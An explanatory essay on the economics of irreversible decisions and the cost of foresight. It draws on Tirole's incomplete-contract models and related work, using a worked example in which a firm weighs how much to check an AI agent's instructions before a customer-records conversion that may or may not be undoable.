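# Irreversible decisions and the value of foreseeing what could go wrong

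## Commitment, foresight and the cost of undoing a mistake

The economics of irreversible decisions is the study of choices that are impossible or expensive to reverse. Its main questions are how much effort to put into finding out beforehand what could go wrong, and whether to go ahead at all. Economists who study contracts came to these questions by asking why people sign agreements that leave out obvious cases. Those who study the environment and business investment came to them by asking when it is better to wait for more information before clearing a forest or building a factory. Both groups rely on a few shared ideas, most of them familiar to anyone who has rented a flat or bought a car.

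A commitment is a step that can be reversed only at a loss or not at all, such as signing a one-year lease or knocking down a wall. A contingency is a circumstance that affects how the commitment turns out, such as the tenant's employer moving to another city in March. When she signs, the tenant does not know whether that will happen, so any judgement about the lease has to weigh outcomes that may never come about. The standard tool for this is expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* applies it to a forest whose future worth is uncertain. For the tenant, suppose that an early move would cost her $4,000 in rent on an empty flat, and that a $300 clause would let her leave early without paying it. If the chance of the move is one in ten, the clause saves her $400 on average,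 which is $100 more than its price.

The expected saving of $400 is an average, and no tenant saves exactly that amount. People who dislike risk would pay more than the average to avoid it. *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values* (Mäler, 2002) describes such people as refusing a fair bet, meaning one with an expected gain of zero. The case for foresight does not depend on disliking risk, and it is easier to follow for someone who cares only about the average.

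### Effort before and effort after

Before signing, the tenant can think about what might happen, ask friends, or pay a lawyer to read the lease. After signing, once the job has moved, she can bargain with the landlord or look for someone to take over the flat. Economists call these two stages *ex ante* (before the fact) and *ex post* (after the fact). Contemplation is costly effort made before committing to find out what could go wrong. The correction cost, a, is the cost of fixing a fault after committing.

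Leaving things until later has considerable appeal because a person then has to correct only what actually goes wrong, whereas thinking ahead takes effort even if nothing does. Most of the mishaps she could worry about never happen.

A contract is a commitment with agreed terms. One important reason to draw one up, according to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a background text on the economists Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström, is to regulate future actions. Even contracts hundreds of pages long leave cases out, because the parties often cannot specify in advance what each of them should do in every eventuality. Economists call such a contract incomplete. In work from the mid-1980s onward, Hart proposed replacing the missing terms with a rule about who decides when the parties cannot agree.

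*Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) attributes missing contract terms to the effort and expense of thinking through what could go wrong. In its model, a buyer and a seller start with a ready-made design, perhaps the standard form in their industry. They know that something might be wrong with it, but not what, and they can spend effort looking for the problem. This can mean discomfort for a manager facing unfamiliar questions, time taken from other business, or fees for lawyers and consultants. Once somebody has thought of a clause, writing it down may take almost no effort or money.

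Tirole gives the example of two firms whose deal depends on the price of oil. They could easily work out that oil may become more expensive and tie the contract price to the oil price, but the possibility may not occur to either of them. As he puts it, a contingency can be "foreseeable (perhaps at a prohibitively high cost), but not necessarily foreseen".

A contingency is foreseeable but not foreseen when effort would have revealed it and nobody made that effort. Other contingencies are beyond anyone's foresight. More thought can help people anticipate a change in the oil price, but it could not have helped a landlord letting out a rooftop in 1900 to write a clause on mobile-phone masts. He would have needed protection that does not depend on naming the case in advance, such as a short lease. The distinction is blurry in practice, because almost everything looks foreseeable after a mishap,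 and a contingency that would have taken ten years of study to find is foreseeable only in a technical sense.

### How far a mistake can be undone

Reversibility is better treated as a matter of degree, although in everyday speech a decision is either reversible or it isn't. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, doubted that a clear line separates the two, and suggested asking at what cost a change can be reversed. Taken strictly, every act is irreversible because time runs one way, so a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Yet many changes that look final can be partly undone. The OECD guide points out that clearing a primary forest for farmland does not rule out a secondary forest later, though the new forest may look just like the old one and still differ from it ecologically. Verbruggen (2013),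 in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, also treats reversibility as a matter of degree, and judges it by how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the decision, and whether something else can replace what was lost.

The cost of undoing a mistake is easier to put into an equation than commitment or foresight. Mäler modeled it by letting a developer restore land later at a fixed price per unit. As that price rises without limit, the model approaches the simpler one in which land cannot be restored.

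A correction cost, a, means little until it is compared with L, the value lost if the fault is never corrected. Five thousand dollars is a lot to pay to fix a typing error in a newsletter, and very little to save a house. If a is smaller than L, a sensible person corrects the fault and pays a. Otherwise, she leaves it alone and loses L. A fault therefore costs the smaller of the two, min(a, L). A mistake is irreversible when its correction cost equals or exceeds the loss, or when no correction exists. Once a has passed L, raising it further changes nothing, so a repair that costs twice the damage leaves the victim in the same position as a repair that is physically impossible.

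Tirole's model covers only reversible decisions. He assumes that correcting a bad design always costs less than the loss it would cause, so the buyer and seller always gain by changing it once they discover the problem. The model therefore excludes faults that nobody will ever repair, although foresight ought to be worth most for those.

Mistakes become irreversible for different reasons. Some are physically impossible to undo, since a pulled wisdom tooth does not grow back. Often, though, a mistake can be corrected but doing so is too expensive. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that cars and office equipment have a resale value well below their purchase cost, even when new. Someone who buys a new car and finds the seats slightly uncomfortable could sell it, but she would lose thousands of dollars, so she puts up with the seats. Sometimes the law or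 other people prevent the correction. Sunstein expects couples to do far more to keep their options open before the wedding where law or custom makes divorce difficult than where divorce is easy. Pindyck gives a business example, capital controls, which are government rules that can stop investors from selling assets and moving the money elsewhere.

Whether a decision can be undone later depends on what makes it hard to reverse. Barriers of cost or law can disappear when prices fall or parliaments rewrite laws, but a lost adult tooth does not grow back. If a correction needs someone else's consent, that person can charge for it. In Tirole's model, the buyer cannot change the design without the seller, and so pays more than the cost of the extra work.

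An irreversible loss can be trivial. Sunstein gives the example of a wisdom tooth. Its loss is permanent, but L is close to zero and nobody thinks special precautions are needed. A kitchen fire may be dreadful even though builders can repair the damage.

Comparing a with L also assumes that both are measured in the same units. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2017) objects that people who call the loss of a species irreversible often mean that what was lost is unlike anything money can buy, and that putting a price on it misdescribes it. Sunstein also allows for losses where people can do something, but not enough, or where outsiders can never know whether it was enough. Dollars are a tolerable measure of the loss of a firm's customer data but a poor measure of a death, and any calculation that uses L has the same problem.

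### The customer records

In a hypothetical example, a firm wants an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps without a person approving each one, to convert its customer records to a new format. All amounts are in thousands of dollars. If the job goes well, the firm gains 30. With probability p = 0.1, the instructions omit a case that matters. For example, some customers might hold two accounts, and the agent merges them because nobody told it about this. If the firm then does nothing, it loses L = 100, which is a net loss of 70 after subtracting the gain of 30.

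A firm that made a backup can restore the records and repeat the job properly for a = 5, while a firm without one cannot correct the mistake. The agent, the instructions and the chance of an omission are the same for both firms, but the fault costs the first firm 5 and the second 100.

Before starting, either firm can think. Let b be the chance that contemplation finds the fault if it is there, and T(b) the cost of reaching that chance:

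T(b) = −[ln(1 − b) + b]

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal cost, the rate at which the cost rises with b, is b/(1 − b). This is one of many formulas that meet Tirole's conditions on thinking costs: not thinking is free, the first moments of thought cost almost nothing, each further gain costs more than the last, and no amount of spending buys certainty. Raising b from 50 to 51 percent costs about $10, while raising it from 98 to 99 percent costs nearly $700.

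| Chance of finding the fault, b | Total cost of thinking, T(b) | Marginal cost, b/(1 − b) | Chance that a fault remains after a search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 1 | 5.3% |
| 0.9 | 1.40 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 0.99 | 3.62 | 99 | 0.1% |

The last column is there because a search that finds nothing does not prove that the instructions are sound. The search may have missed a fault, so the firm can only lower its estimate of the probability of one, from p to p(1 − b)/(1 − pb), a formula that also comes from Tirole.

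The case is much simpler than real decisions. If the firm finds a fault beforehand, fixing it costs nothing extra, because the firm only has to add a line to the instructions. If the firm misses a fault, it discovers it as soon as the job is done, whereas a bad merge in a real database may go unnoticed until the firm has overwritten its old backups. The firm cares only about expected value. It also has nobody to bargain with, whereas Tirole's buyer thinks partly to avoid paying the seller for a later change.

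A firm also doesn't always know beforehand whether it could undo a mistake. Mäler deals with this by assigning a probability that a step will prove irreversible. For example, if a firm relies on an untested backup and one restore in twenty fails, a fault costs 5 in nineteen cases and 100 in the other. The average is 9.75, almost double the 5 the firm thought it was risking.

A firm that gave the matter no thought would expect 30 − 0.1 × 5 = 29.5 with a reliable backup and 30 − 0.1 × 100 = 20 without one. Both figures are well above zero, so starting the agent straight away looks reasonable for either firm. But the first few hundred dollars' worth of thinking gives a good chance of catching the omission, and the firm without a backup has far more to lose by missing it. To decide how much to think before starting, each firm should weigh the cost of a little more thought against the average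 loss it would prevent, which depends on whether the omission would cost 5 or 100. In deciding whether to start at all, a firm may also do better to wait if waiting would bring information that no amount of thinking can.

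## How much to think when a mistake can be corrected cheaply

Suppose that the firm with the customer records hires a contractor to convert them, instead of running an AI agent itself. The firm now has somebody to bargain with, which puts it in the position of the buyer in the model that Tirole published in the *American Economic Review* in 2009. The job is worth 30 more to the firm than it costs the contractor, again in thousands of dollars, and p = 0.1 and L = 100 as before. (Tirole writes ρ for p and Δ for L.)

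The ready-made design is the contractor's standard conversion script. It might wrongly merge customers who hold two accounts, and neither side could yet describe the better design.

Before signing, the firm can spend T(b) on thinking, which reveals the better design with probability b if the script is unsuitable. The contractor cannot see how much the firm has thought. The two then agree on a design and a price. If the firm has found the better design, the contract specifies it, and delivering it costs the contractor no more than running the script. Otherwise, the contract specifies the script. The firm learns whether the script was right only after the contractor has done the work and the firm has taken possession. If it was wrong, they renegotiate, and the contractor makes the change at an extra cost of a.

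In the model, both parties know p and L, which is a generous assumption. A contractor who has run the same script for two hundred clients may have a decent idea of how often it goes wrong. It is harder to see how someone who can't say what might go wrong could estimate how large the loss would be.

### The efficient amount of thinking

The efficient amount of thinking is the amount that leaves the firm and the contractor with the most between them. Payments from one to the other cancel out, so only two costs matter. One is the thinking, T(b). The other is the correction, a, which arises when there is a fault and the firm has missed it, and the chance of that is p(1 − b). The pair therefore does best when T(b) + p(1 − b)a is as small as possible. Raising b slightly adds the marginal cost of thinking, T′(b), and saves p·a on average, so more thinking is worthwhile until

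T′(b) = p·a

The loss L does not appear in this condition, because the two of them always correct a fault and nobody ever loses the 100.

If correction is free, the efficient amount of thinking is zero for any thinking costs that meet Tirole's conditions. Nine times out of ten there is no fault to find, and the tenth time the firm learns of the fault on delivery, when the contractor can fix it for free.

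A firm with a backup has a correction cost of 5, so p·a is 0.5. The marginal cost of thinking, b/(1 − b), reaches 0.5 at b = 1/3. Thinking up to that point costs 0.07, or about $70. The firm is right to stop there, even though it will miss two faults out of three. Its expected cost for thinking and correction is about $405, compared with $500 if it does no thinking and $1,450 if it thinks hard enough to catch nine faults in ten. The one-third figure depends on the formula for thinking costs. If thinking cost a tenth as much, the efficient b would be 0.83.

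The same calculation applies to a firm that does the conversion itself and can restore its own backup, because it can correct a mistake without anyone's consent.

### Why the buyer thinks more than that

A firm that depends on a contractor to correct mistakes thinks more than the efficient amount, because it also cares about how the two of them divide the money. Suppose the firm has taken delivery and found the accounts merged, and will lose 100 if they stay that way. Only the contractor can fix this, and can do so at no cost. If the two have equal bargaining power, the contractor's share of the gain from agreeing, σ, is 1/2, so the firm pays 50. Economists call this a hold-up, meaning that one party uses the other's dependence, once the commitment is made, to get better terms.

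The contractor accepts a lower price at the start because it knows that it may get this opportunity. With no risk of a fault, the two sides would split the gain of 30, and the contractor would charge 15 above its cost. After a search finds nothing, the price falls by p̂σL, where p̂ = p(1 − b)/(1 − pb) is the remaining chance of a fault.

To see what finding a fault is worth to the firm, take a case in which the script is unsuitable. A firm that found this out in time pays 15 above cost for the right design. A firm that did not find out gets the discount of p̂σL, but later pays a for the contractor's extra work and σ(L − a) on top. Finding the fault therefore saves the firm a + σ(L − a) − p̂σL. Since there is a fault to find with probability p, the firm thinks until

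T′(b) = p·a + p[σ(L − a) − p̂σL]

The saved adjustment, p·a, is the same as in the efficient condition. The avoided hold-up, pσ(L − a), is money that would otherwise go to the contractor, so it benefits the firm without increasing the two parties' combined gain. The lost discount, p·p̂σL, reduces the firm's gain from thinking, because a contractor who has agreed to deliver the right design no longer expects to be paid for a change later and so charges the full price.

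| With σ = 1/2, in thousands of dollars | Free correction (a = 0) | Correction cost a = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Saved adjustment, p·a | 0 | 0.50 |
| Avoided hold-up, pσ(L − a) | 5.00 | 4.75 |
| Lost discount, p·p̂σL | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Gain from a little more thinking | 4.91 | 5.16 |
| The firm's choice of b | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Efficient b | 0 | 0.33 |

When the contractor can fix a fault for free, the firm still thinks to b = 0.83 and spends about $950 looking for it. When correction costs 5, the firm spends about $980, although $70 would be efficient. The correction cost hardly affects how much the firm thinks because nearly all of the firm's gain comes from avoiding the hold-up.

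Tirole calls such contracts too complete. He measures a contract's completeness by the resources the parties spend on identifying the right design, not by the length of the document, so a contract is too complete when they spend more than the efficient amount. He describes the extra effort as rent-seeking, the economists' term for spending resources to get a larger share of a sum without making the sum larger.

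The thinking does not even make the firm richer on average. With free correction and b = 0.83, a fault remains in 1.8 percent of the contracts that the firm and the contractor sign for the standard script. The average hold-up on those contracts is 0.92, equal to the discount. On average, the contractor ends up with 15 and the firm with 15 minus the 0.95 it spent on thinking, so the firm bears the whole waste.

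The firm would be better off if it could promise not to think. The contractor would then allow for the full 10 percent risk and cut its price by 5, which would exactly offset the firm's paying 50 on one job in ten. But the contractor cannot check that the firm keeps the promise. Once quoted the lower price, the firm could think in secret, and whenever it found a fault it would pay 15 above cost for the right design instead of 10 now and 50 later. The firm would gain by thinking to b = 0.82. The contractor expects this, so it does not offer the discount.

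Buyers do not always think too much. In the model they do so when

a < L(1 − p)/(1 − pb)

The fraction (1 − p)/(1 − pb) lies between 1 − p and 1. So with p = 0.1, the firm thinks too much whenever a correction costs less than 90, regardless of the formula for the cost of thinking. With the formula in the example, it thinks too much whenever a correction costs less than about 99. Above that, it thinks slightly too little, because it pays for all of the thinking while the contractor shares the saving.

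Over-thinking also depends on the contractor's bargaining power, σ. If σ is zero, the firm's condition reduces to T′(b) = p·a and it thinks the efficient amount. If σ is so high that the firm gets very little of the gain from a deal, its share doesn't make up for the effort of thinking the deal through. The firm then sometimes thinks hard and sometimes hardly at all. The contractor can't tell which, and sometimes asks a price that is too high for a firm that has barely thought. Negotiations therefore fail some of the time, although both sides would gain from a deal. In the example with free correction, this happens only if the firm's share is below about 5 percent.

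A reputation for carefulness can also lose a buyer money. The contractor gives a bigger discount to a firm it believes is inexperienced, so Tirole concludes that a buyer should ideally be bright without seeming so. Pavan and Tirole (2022), in *Exposure to the Unexpected, Duty of Disclosure, and Contract Design*, show that the seller's expectations can trap a buyer into being careful. A seller who expects a careful buyer offers little discount, which makes it more worthwhile for the buyer to be careful. If the seller had expected little thinking, the same buyer might have thought little and been better off. Tirole's earlier paper rules this out by assuming that the marginal cost of thinking rises steeply enough, as it does in the example.

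### The seller's silence

The contractor may be the one who notices the problem, since it has run the script before and may know about customers with two accounts. With free correction, it earns 15 above cost if it warns the firm before signing. If it keeps quiet, it earns 14.08 after discounting, and then 50 for the change. It cannot sell the warning instead, because describing the better design reveals that the firm needs it.

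A seller's silence about a known flaw depends on the flaw being correctable. Pavan and Tirole find that when a later change would be too expensive, a seller who knows of a flaw always reveals it before signing. When the parties can renegotiate, the seller reveals it only if the adjustment would cost enough. A seller may also sign first and mention the flaw soon afterwards, while little work has been wasted and its bargaining position is still good. A cheap correction limits the damage from a flaw, but it also makes keeping quiet more profitable for the seller.

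The law could require sellers to disclose the flaws they know about. Pavan and Tirole conclude that this is always best if the seller learned of the flaw without looking for it. When sellers have to search, a duty to disclose gives them less reason to search. It can also lead a seller who discovers a flaw only after signing to keep quiet, because the seller may be unable to prove that it didn't know earlier. Herweg and Schmidt (2020), in *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies*, study buyers who invite bids for a complex product. Sellers who spot flaws in the buyer's design have no incentive to report them early if the auction is on price alone, but a two-stage auction can give them one.

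### Ways to reduce wasted thinking

In Tirole's model, competition between contractors does not reduce the firm's thinking, because the firm still depends on one contractor once it has signed. Contractors bid below cost to win the job, expecting to profit from later changes, so the firm gets a better price. Competition may even add to the waste. Contractors who bid below cost lose money if no change is needed, so they too have a reason to study the design.

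The contract could instead require the contractor to make any later change at cost, which would remove the hold-up. Tirole gives several reasons not to do this. Fixing a fault may take ingenuity, and a contractor who earns nothing from the solution has little reason to look for one. If a court could not tell the resulting fault from an original flaw, a buyer entitled to free changes might also neglect or damage the product and then demand a repair.

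Trust works better, because a firm has no reason to think ahead at all if it knows that the contractor will make a fair correction whatever the contract says, and that the correction will be free. Tirole cites interviews that the legal scholar Stewart Macaulay published in 1963, in which businessmen said they settled problems by telephone and would not quote contract clauses at people they hoped to deal with again. Economists had usually explained such long relationships as a response to incomplete contracts. Tirole argues that the relationships also cause the incompleteness, since people who trust each other can leave out more. Ownership can also reduce the need to think ahead, because a firm that buys the contractor's technology can make its own corrections, though the purchase has costs too. Tirole notes that local governments in the United States tend to provide complex services themselves,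 which fits this account, although complex services may also be hard to buy for other reasons.

There is good evidence that detailed contracts are expensive. Tirole cites British deals in which private companies finance and run public facilities under long contracts. Negotiating the London Underground contract cost £180 million, not counting the bidders' own costs. For hospitals, outside advisers alone cost an average of 3.7 percent of the capital value. These figures do not show that anyone thought too much, because they include haggling over the price, and because faults in a contract to run a railway for decades may be very expensive to correct, in which case a great deal of thinking would be efficient.

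In the model, the firm looks for faults much harder than it should before signing, then stops as soon as it has signed, even if finding a fault before delivery would still save the whole correction cost. With a = 5, it would keep only half of that saving, so the marginal benefit of more thinking is 0.25 to the firm, while the marginal cost has already reached 5.16.

### Thinking that takes time

Thinking can also take time. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2005), in *Thinking Ahead*, model an investor who pays for a project, waits to see which of two situations arises, and then chooses between a safe action with a known return and a risky one. She can learn what the risky action would return only by thinking, and each period of thought has some chance of giving her the answer. If she thinks before investing, she delays the whole project. If she waits until a situation arises, she delays only the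 return and never has to think about the other situation. *Thinking Ahead* assumes that the project is worthwhile even if she always takes the safe action, so thinking ahead only lets her react faster. When the project is cheap relative to its returns, she does best to invest at once and think later. When it is expensive, she plans for both situations first. At intermediate costs, she thinks about one of them and invests if the news is good. She should start with the likelier or the easier one, and if there are very many possible decisions, she should act on her best guess and postpone all the thinking. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud (2010), in *Satisficing Contracts*, apply the idea to two parties, who may leave some future transactions open and agree only on which of them will decide.

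In these models, people get another chance after committing. Tirole's buyer can always have the design changed. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's investor cannot get her money back once she has invested, but she can still choose what to do when she sees which situation has arisen, and the safe action always covers her outlay. So it can make sense for both to leave questions unanswered at the start. The firm without a backup has no second chance, so its calculation must again include the loss L.

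## How much to think when a mistake cannot be corrected

The firm without a backup cannot use Tirole's efficient condition, T′(b) = p·a, because it has no repair to buy. A missed fault costs min(a, L), so the firm should make T(b) + p(1 − b)·min(a, L) as small as possible, which means thinking until

T′(b) = p·min(a, L)

Tirole derived this condition for correction costs below L. Extending it to faults that nobody will repair goes beyond his paper.

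The value of foresight rises with the correction cost, a, until a reaches L, and then stops rising. With the same numbers as before (p = 0.1, L = 100, amounts in thousands of dollars), the best the firm can do is as follows.

| Correction cost, a | Best b | Cost of thinking | Thinking plus remaining expected loss | Expected loss with no thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
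| 20 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 1.10 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 1.79 | 5.00 |
| 100 or more, or no correction exists | 0.91 | 1.49 | 2.40 | 10.00 |

The last row shows the firm without a backup. It should think until the marginal cost of thinking reaches pL = 10, which happens at b = 10/11. That much thinking costs about $1,490, roughly twenty times the $70 that the firm with a backup should spend. The firm without a backup will still miss one fault in eleven, which costs it another $910 on average.

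A firm that has only run jobs it could undo may bring the same habits to one it can't. If a firm without a backup thinks only to b = 1/3, its total expected cost is 6.74 instead of 2.40, a waste of about $4,340. The opposite mistake is cheaper. If a firm with a backup thinks as hard as if it had none, its expected cost is 1.53 instead of 0.41, a waste of about $1,130.

The same condition applies to a firm that is unsure whether it can undo a mistake, if the average cost of a missed fault replaces min(a, L). With the untested backup that fails one time in twenty, that average was 9.75. The best b is then 0.49 and the firm should spend about $190 on thinking, more than twice as much as with a reliable backup.

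### Why a buyer may think too little

Suppose that the firm hires the contractor again, and that this time nobody can separate the accounts once the script has merged them. In the model with a contractor, the firm thinks until

T′(b) = p·a + p[σ(L − a) − p̂σL]

As the correction cost a approaches the loss L, the hold-up term σ(L − a) shrinks to zero, because a repair that costs as much as the damage leaves no gain for the contractor to share. The right-hand side becomes pL(1 − σp̂), which is less than the efficient pL. Tirole draws the same conclusion, noting that the contract is "too incomplete" when renegotiation brings no gain. He does not treat correction costs above L, but the same expression holds there because the firm bears the loss.

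The firm thinks too little because it loses the contractor's discount, σp̂L (about $500 here), if its search finds the fault. The contractor gains that $500 without paying for the search.

With these numbers, the firm spends about $4 less on thinking than it should, which costs the two of them together about one cent. Its gain from a little more thinking is 9.95 instead of 10, so it stops at b = 0.9087 instead of 0.9091. When correction was free, the firm wasted $950. Its spending is close to efficient when the mistake cannot be corrected mostly because the efficient amount rises from zero to $1,490, while its own spending rises only from $950 to $1,485.

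The shortfall depends on p̂, the chance that a fault remains after a search finds nothing. p̂ is large when the standard script is often wrong and when thinking is so expensive that the firm does little of it. The next table varies both, keeping σ = 1/2 and L = 100. It sets the gain from the job at 100, since a job with an even chance of losing 100 would not be worth starting for 30.

| Chance of a fault, p | Cost of thinking | Efficient spending | Firm's spending | Shortfall |
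|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | As before | 1.489 | 1.485 | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 100 times higher | 0.440 | 0.403 | 8% |
| 0.5 | As before | 2.951 | 2.942 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 100 times higher | 7.21 | 4.99 | 31% |

Even in the last row, where the firm spends almost a third too little on thinking, the two parties together lose only about $270, because thinking slightly more or less than the best amount makes little difference. A stronger contractor would make the gap wider. Under-thinking therefore does occur, but the effect is weak, and over-thinking is the larger worry wherever a contractor can repair the fault cheaply. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud also found that conflicts between contracting parties tend to make contracts too complete.

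Tirole shows that a seller who knows of a flaw keeps quiet under exactly the condition that makes the buyer think too much. If nobody can repair the fault, the contractor does better by disclosing it, earning 15 above cost instead of 14.5. So before an irreversible job, the firm may learn a lot by asking the contractor what tends to go wrong.

### The most that foresight can be worth

So far the firm has always gone ahead. It could instead leave its records in the old format, with no gain or loss, and this option limits the value of foresight.

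Imagine a consultant who can tell the firm for certain whether the instructions contain a fault and how to mend it. With that advice, the firm is sure of its gain, G = 30. Without it, the firm can run the agent and expect G − pL, or do nothing and get zero. The advice is worth the difference between G and the better of those two, which is

min(G, pL)

With L = 100, this is 10. With L = 1,000, running the agent without advice would lose 70 on average, so the firm would not run it. The consultant's help is then worth 30, the gain the firm would otherwise forgo. The help would still be worth only 30 if the records were worth a billion dollars. Past L = 300, a bigger loss is a stronger reason not to run the agent without advice, but it doesn't increase what the firm should pay for that advice.

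A less able consultant may know that something is wrong without knowing how to mend it, in which case the firm can only drop the job. A warning of that kind is worth

min((1 − p)G, p(L − G))

as long as L is larger than G. (If it were smaller, the firm would come out ahead even with the fault and would ignore the warning.) With L = 100, the warning is worth 7, and it can never be worth more than 27. The firm's own thinking is worth less too if it yields only warnings. The best b falls from 0.91 to 0.875, and the spending from $1,490 to about $1,200.

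Both formulas are cases of the value of perfect information, the gain from learning the truth before choosing, though neither is in Tirole's paper. The value of information also limits the gain from delaying an irreversible step to use later news. According to *Information and the concept of option value* (1989), the gain from delay cannot exceed the value of the information when the only choice is between developing a site fully and not developing it at all, but this result needs modifying when partial development is possible.

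The limit rises if doing nothing also costs money. Suppose the old format will lose technical support and staying with it would cost the firm 50. The consultant's full advice is then worth up to 80, the 30 the firm would gain plus the 50 it would avoid losing. People who face an irreversible choice often have no harmless alternative. A patient deciding whether to have a risky operation may also be harmed by going without it, so careful thought may be worth far more to her than the benefit of the operation alone would suggest.

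### Faults that no search would find

Under the formula for the cost of thinking, the firm can get as close to certainty as it likes, at a price that rises slowly. Each tenfold increase in L raises the best amount to spend on thinking by only a little over $2,000. Taken literally, this means the firm should run the agent for a gain of $30,000 even if a missed fault would cost $1 billion, because it could first spend about $10,500 on thinking and cut the chance of missing a fault to one in a hundred thousand.

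Some faults cannot be foreseen, however much one thinks. A landlord letting out his rooftop in 1900 could not have foreseen mobile-phone masts. Suppose that thinking can find at most 95 percent of faults, however much the firm spends. Reaching that limit costs 2.05 (in thousands of dollars) and leaves a 0.5 percent chance of disaster (0.1 × 0.05). The expected value of going ahead is then 30 − 2.05 − 0.005L, which turns negative once L passes about 5,590, or $5.59 million.

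| Loss, L | Expected value with no thinking | With the best amount of thinking and no ceiling | With thinking that finds at most 95% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 27.6 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | −70 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| 5,590 | −529 | 23.7 | 0.0 |
| 10,000 | −970 | 23.1 | −22.0 |
| 1,000,000 | −99,970 | 18.5 | −4,972 |

The ceiling begins to matter at L = 190, since below that the firm would not want to find more than 95 percent of faults. Between 190 and 5,590, the firm thinks as much as is useful and then takes the risk. Above 5,590, it should not go ahead. Raising the ceiling to 99 percent moves this upper threshold from 5,590 to about 26,400, so better searching widens the range of jobs worth doing, but some losses are still too large. These results go beyond Tirole's model, in which enough spending finds any fault.

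The difficulty in practice is that nobody knows how much can be foreseen. A team that has looked for a month and found nothing new can't tell whether it has found everything that could go wrong or has reached the limit of its own imagination.

When the loss is very large, the model also implies that the firm should still do some thinking, but run the agent only if it finds and fixes a fault. The instructions are then certain to be right, because the model allows for only one fault. If the firm finds nothing, a fault may remain, so it should drop the job. This is odd, since few people would trust a set of instructions more because somebody had just found a serious mistake in it. Tirole considers a buyer who similarly signs only after discovering the better design, and shows that a buyer with a large enough share of the gain does better to sign whether or not they discover it.

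### More than one fault

In one variation of his model, Tirole drops the assumption of a single fault and lets each corrected design be wrong with the same probability as the first. When correction is free, the buyer then examines each design less carefully, because finding a fault only leads to another search, and the final design is more likely to be wrong. The effect is small for the firm without a backup. If each corrected set of instructions has a new 10 percent chance of a fault, the best b falls from 0.909 to 0.907, and the total expected cost rises from 2.40 to 2.64. With a 50 percent chance of a new fault each time, the total would be nearly twice what it is with a single fault.

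The instructions can also contain several faults at once, each needing its own search. Suppose each possible fault has a 10 percent chance of being there and would separately cost the firm 100. If the job goes ahead, searching for any one of them saves 7.60 on average, but an expected cost of 2.40 remains even after the best search. With thirteen possible faults, the remaining costs total 31.20, which is more than the job is worth. The firm should therefore not run the agent, even though each search would be worthwhile if it did.

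Sometimes the losses overlap because two faults threaten the same records. Preventing one fault is then worth less, because the other may destroy the records anyway. If nobody examines the second fault, there is a 10 percent chance that it will destroy them, and the gain from a little more thinking about the first falls from 10 to 9.

The effect is reversed for dangers large enough to change how rich a whole society is. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that will each halve consumption at a future date unless society averts them. They assume that people value extra consumption much more when they have less of it. If only one disaster threatened, society would give up as much as 33 percent of its consumption, now and at that date, to avert it. If both threatened, it would give up as much as 40 percent to avert just one, because the other would leave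 people poorer and a further loss would then hurt them more.

Yet society would pay at most 60 percent to avert both, not 80 percent, because the first sacrifice makes the next one more painful. If averting each disaster costs 35 percent, both projects look worthwhile when judged separately, but society does best to avert exactly one. Starting with the worst disaster can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give an example with three disasters where averting the worst is the best single choice, averting all three is better, and averting only the two lesser ones is best. They add that judging each project separately works when the projects are small compared with the economy and not too numerous. A few checks on a customer database meet both conditions.

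Spending more to prevent one loss can also reduce spending to prevent another. *Optimal Prevention for Multiple Risks* (Courbage, Loubergé and Peter, 2017) models a person who dislikes risk and pays now to make a later loss less likely. Adding a second risk that she can do nothing about makes her spend more on preventing the first, even if the two losses tend not to happen together. When she can spend on preventing both, a rule that makes her spend more on one leads her to spend less on the other. If a firm makes its staff complete a long checklist for known faults, they may look less hard for others.

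### Owners who dislike risk

These figures for the firm are all averages, and Tirole assumes that both parties care only about averages. An owner who dreads losing 100 will often think harder than one who does not, but there are exceptions.

In *Prevention and precaution*, Courbage, Rey and Treich survey research on two kinds of protection. Self-insurance, such as a backup, makes a loss smaller, and self-protection, such as thinking beforehand, makes it less likely. Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that people who dislike risk more always choose more self-insurance, but not always more self-protection. Paying for thought makes the owner poorer in every outcome, including the worst one, where she misses the fault and loses the records.

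For people with one simple type of preference, described by a quadratic function, greater dislike of risk leads to more prevention when the probability of loss is below one half and less when it is above. One explanation is that lowering a small probability makes the outcome more predictable, while lowering a large one, say from 90 to 80 percent, makes it less predictable. The threshold may differ for other preferences.

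The customer records are a case where dislike of risk calls for more thinking. If the owner has 120 besides the gain from the job and values every doubling of her wealth equally, her best b is 0.943 instead of 0.909, and she should spend about $1,920 on thinking instead of $1,490.

How much to think also depends on prudence, which in economics means a tendency to save more when the future becomes riskier. Eeckhoudt and Gollier found that prudence tends to work against prevention. When the chance of a loss is about one half, a prudent person spends less on prevention than someone who cares only about averages, because she would rather keep the money for the bad outcome. Menegatti showed in 2009 that the result reverses if she pays in one period and faces the loss in the next. She then pays for the thinking while she faces no risk, and is glad to give up some money to be better off later. Menegatti's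 model suits a loss that may come years after the decision, while Eeckhoudt and Gollier's suits the records, where the firm pays for the thinking and discovers any fault in the same few weeks.

Paying for prevention only when things go well avoids part of the problem. *The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) describes a variation of the standard model based on lawyers who collect a fee only if they win. If the firm's reviewer worked on those terms, the reviewer's fee would not make the firm's worst outcome worse, though the fee for a successful job would presumably have to be higher.

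A backup is not a safe choice for every cautious owner either, because it may fail. Someone who pays for a backup that will not restore loses both the records and the price of the backup. Courbage and colleagues report that when protection may fail, greater dislike of risk no longer reliably leads to more self-insurance.

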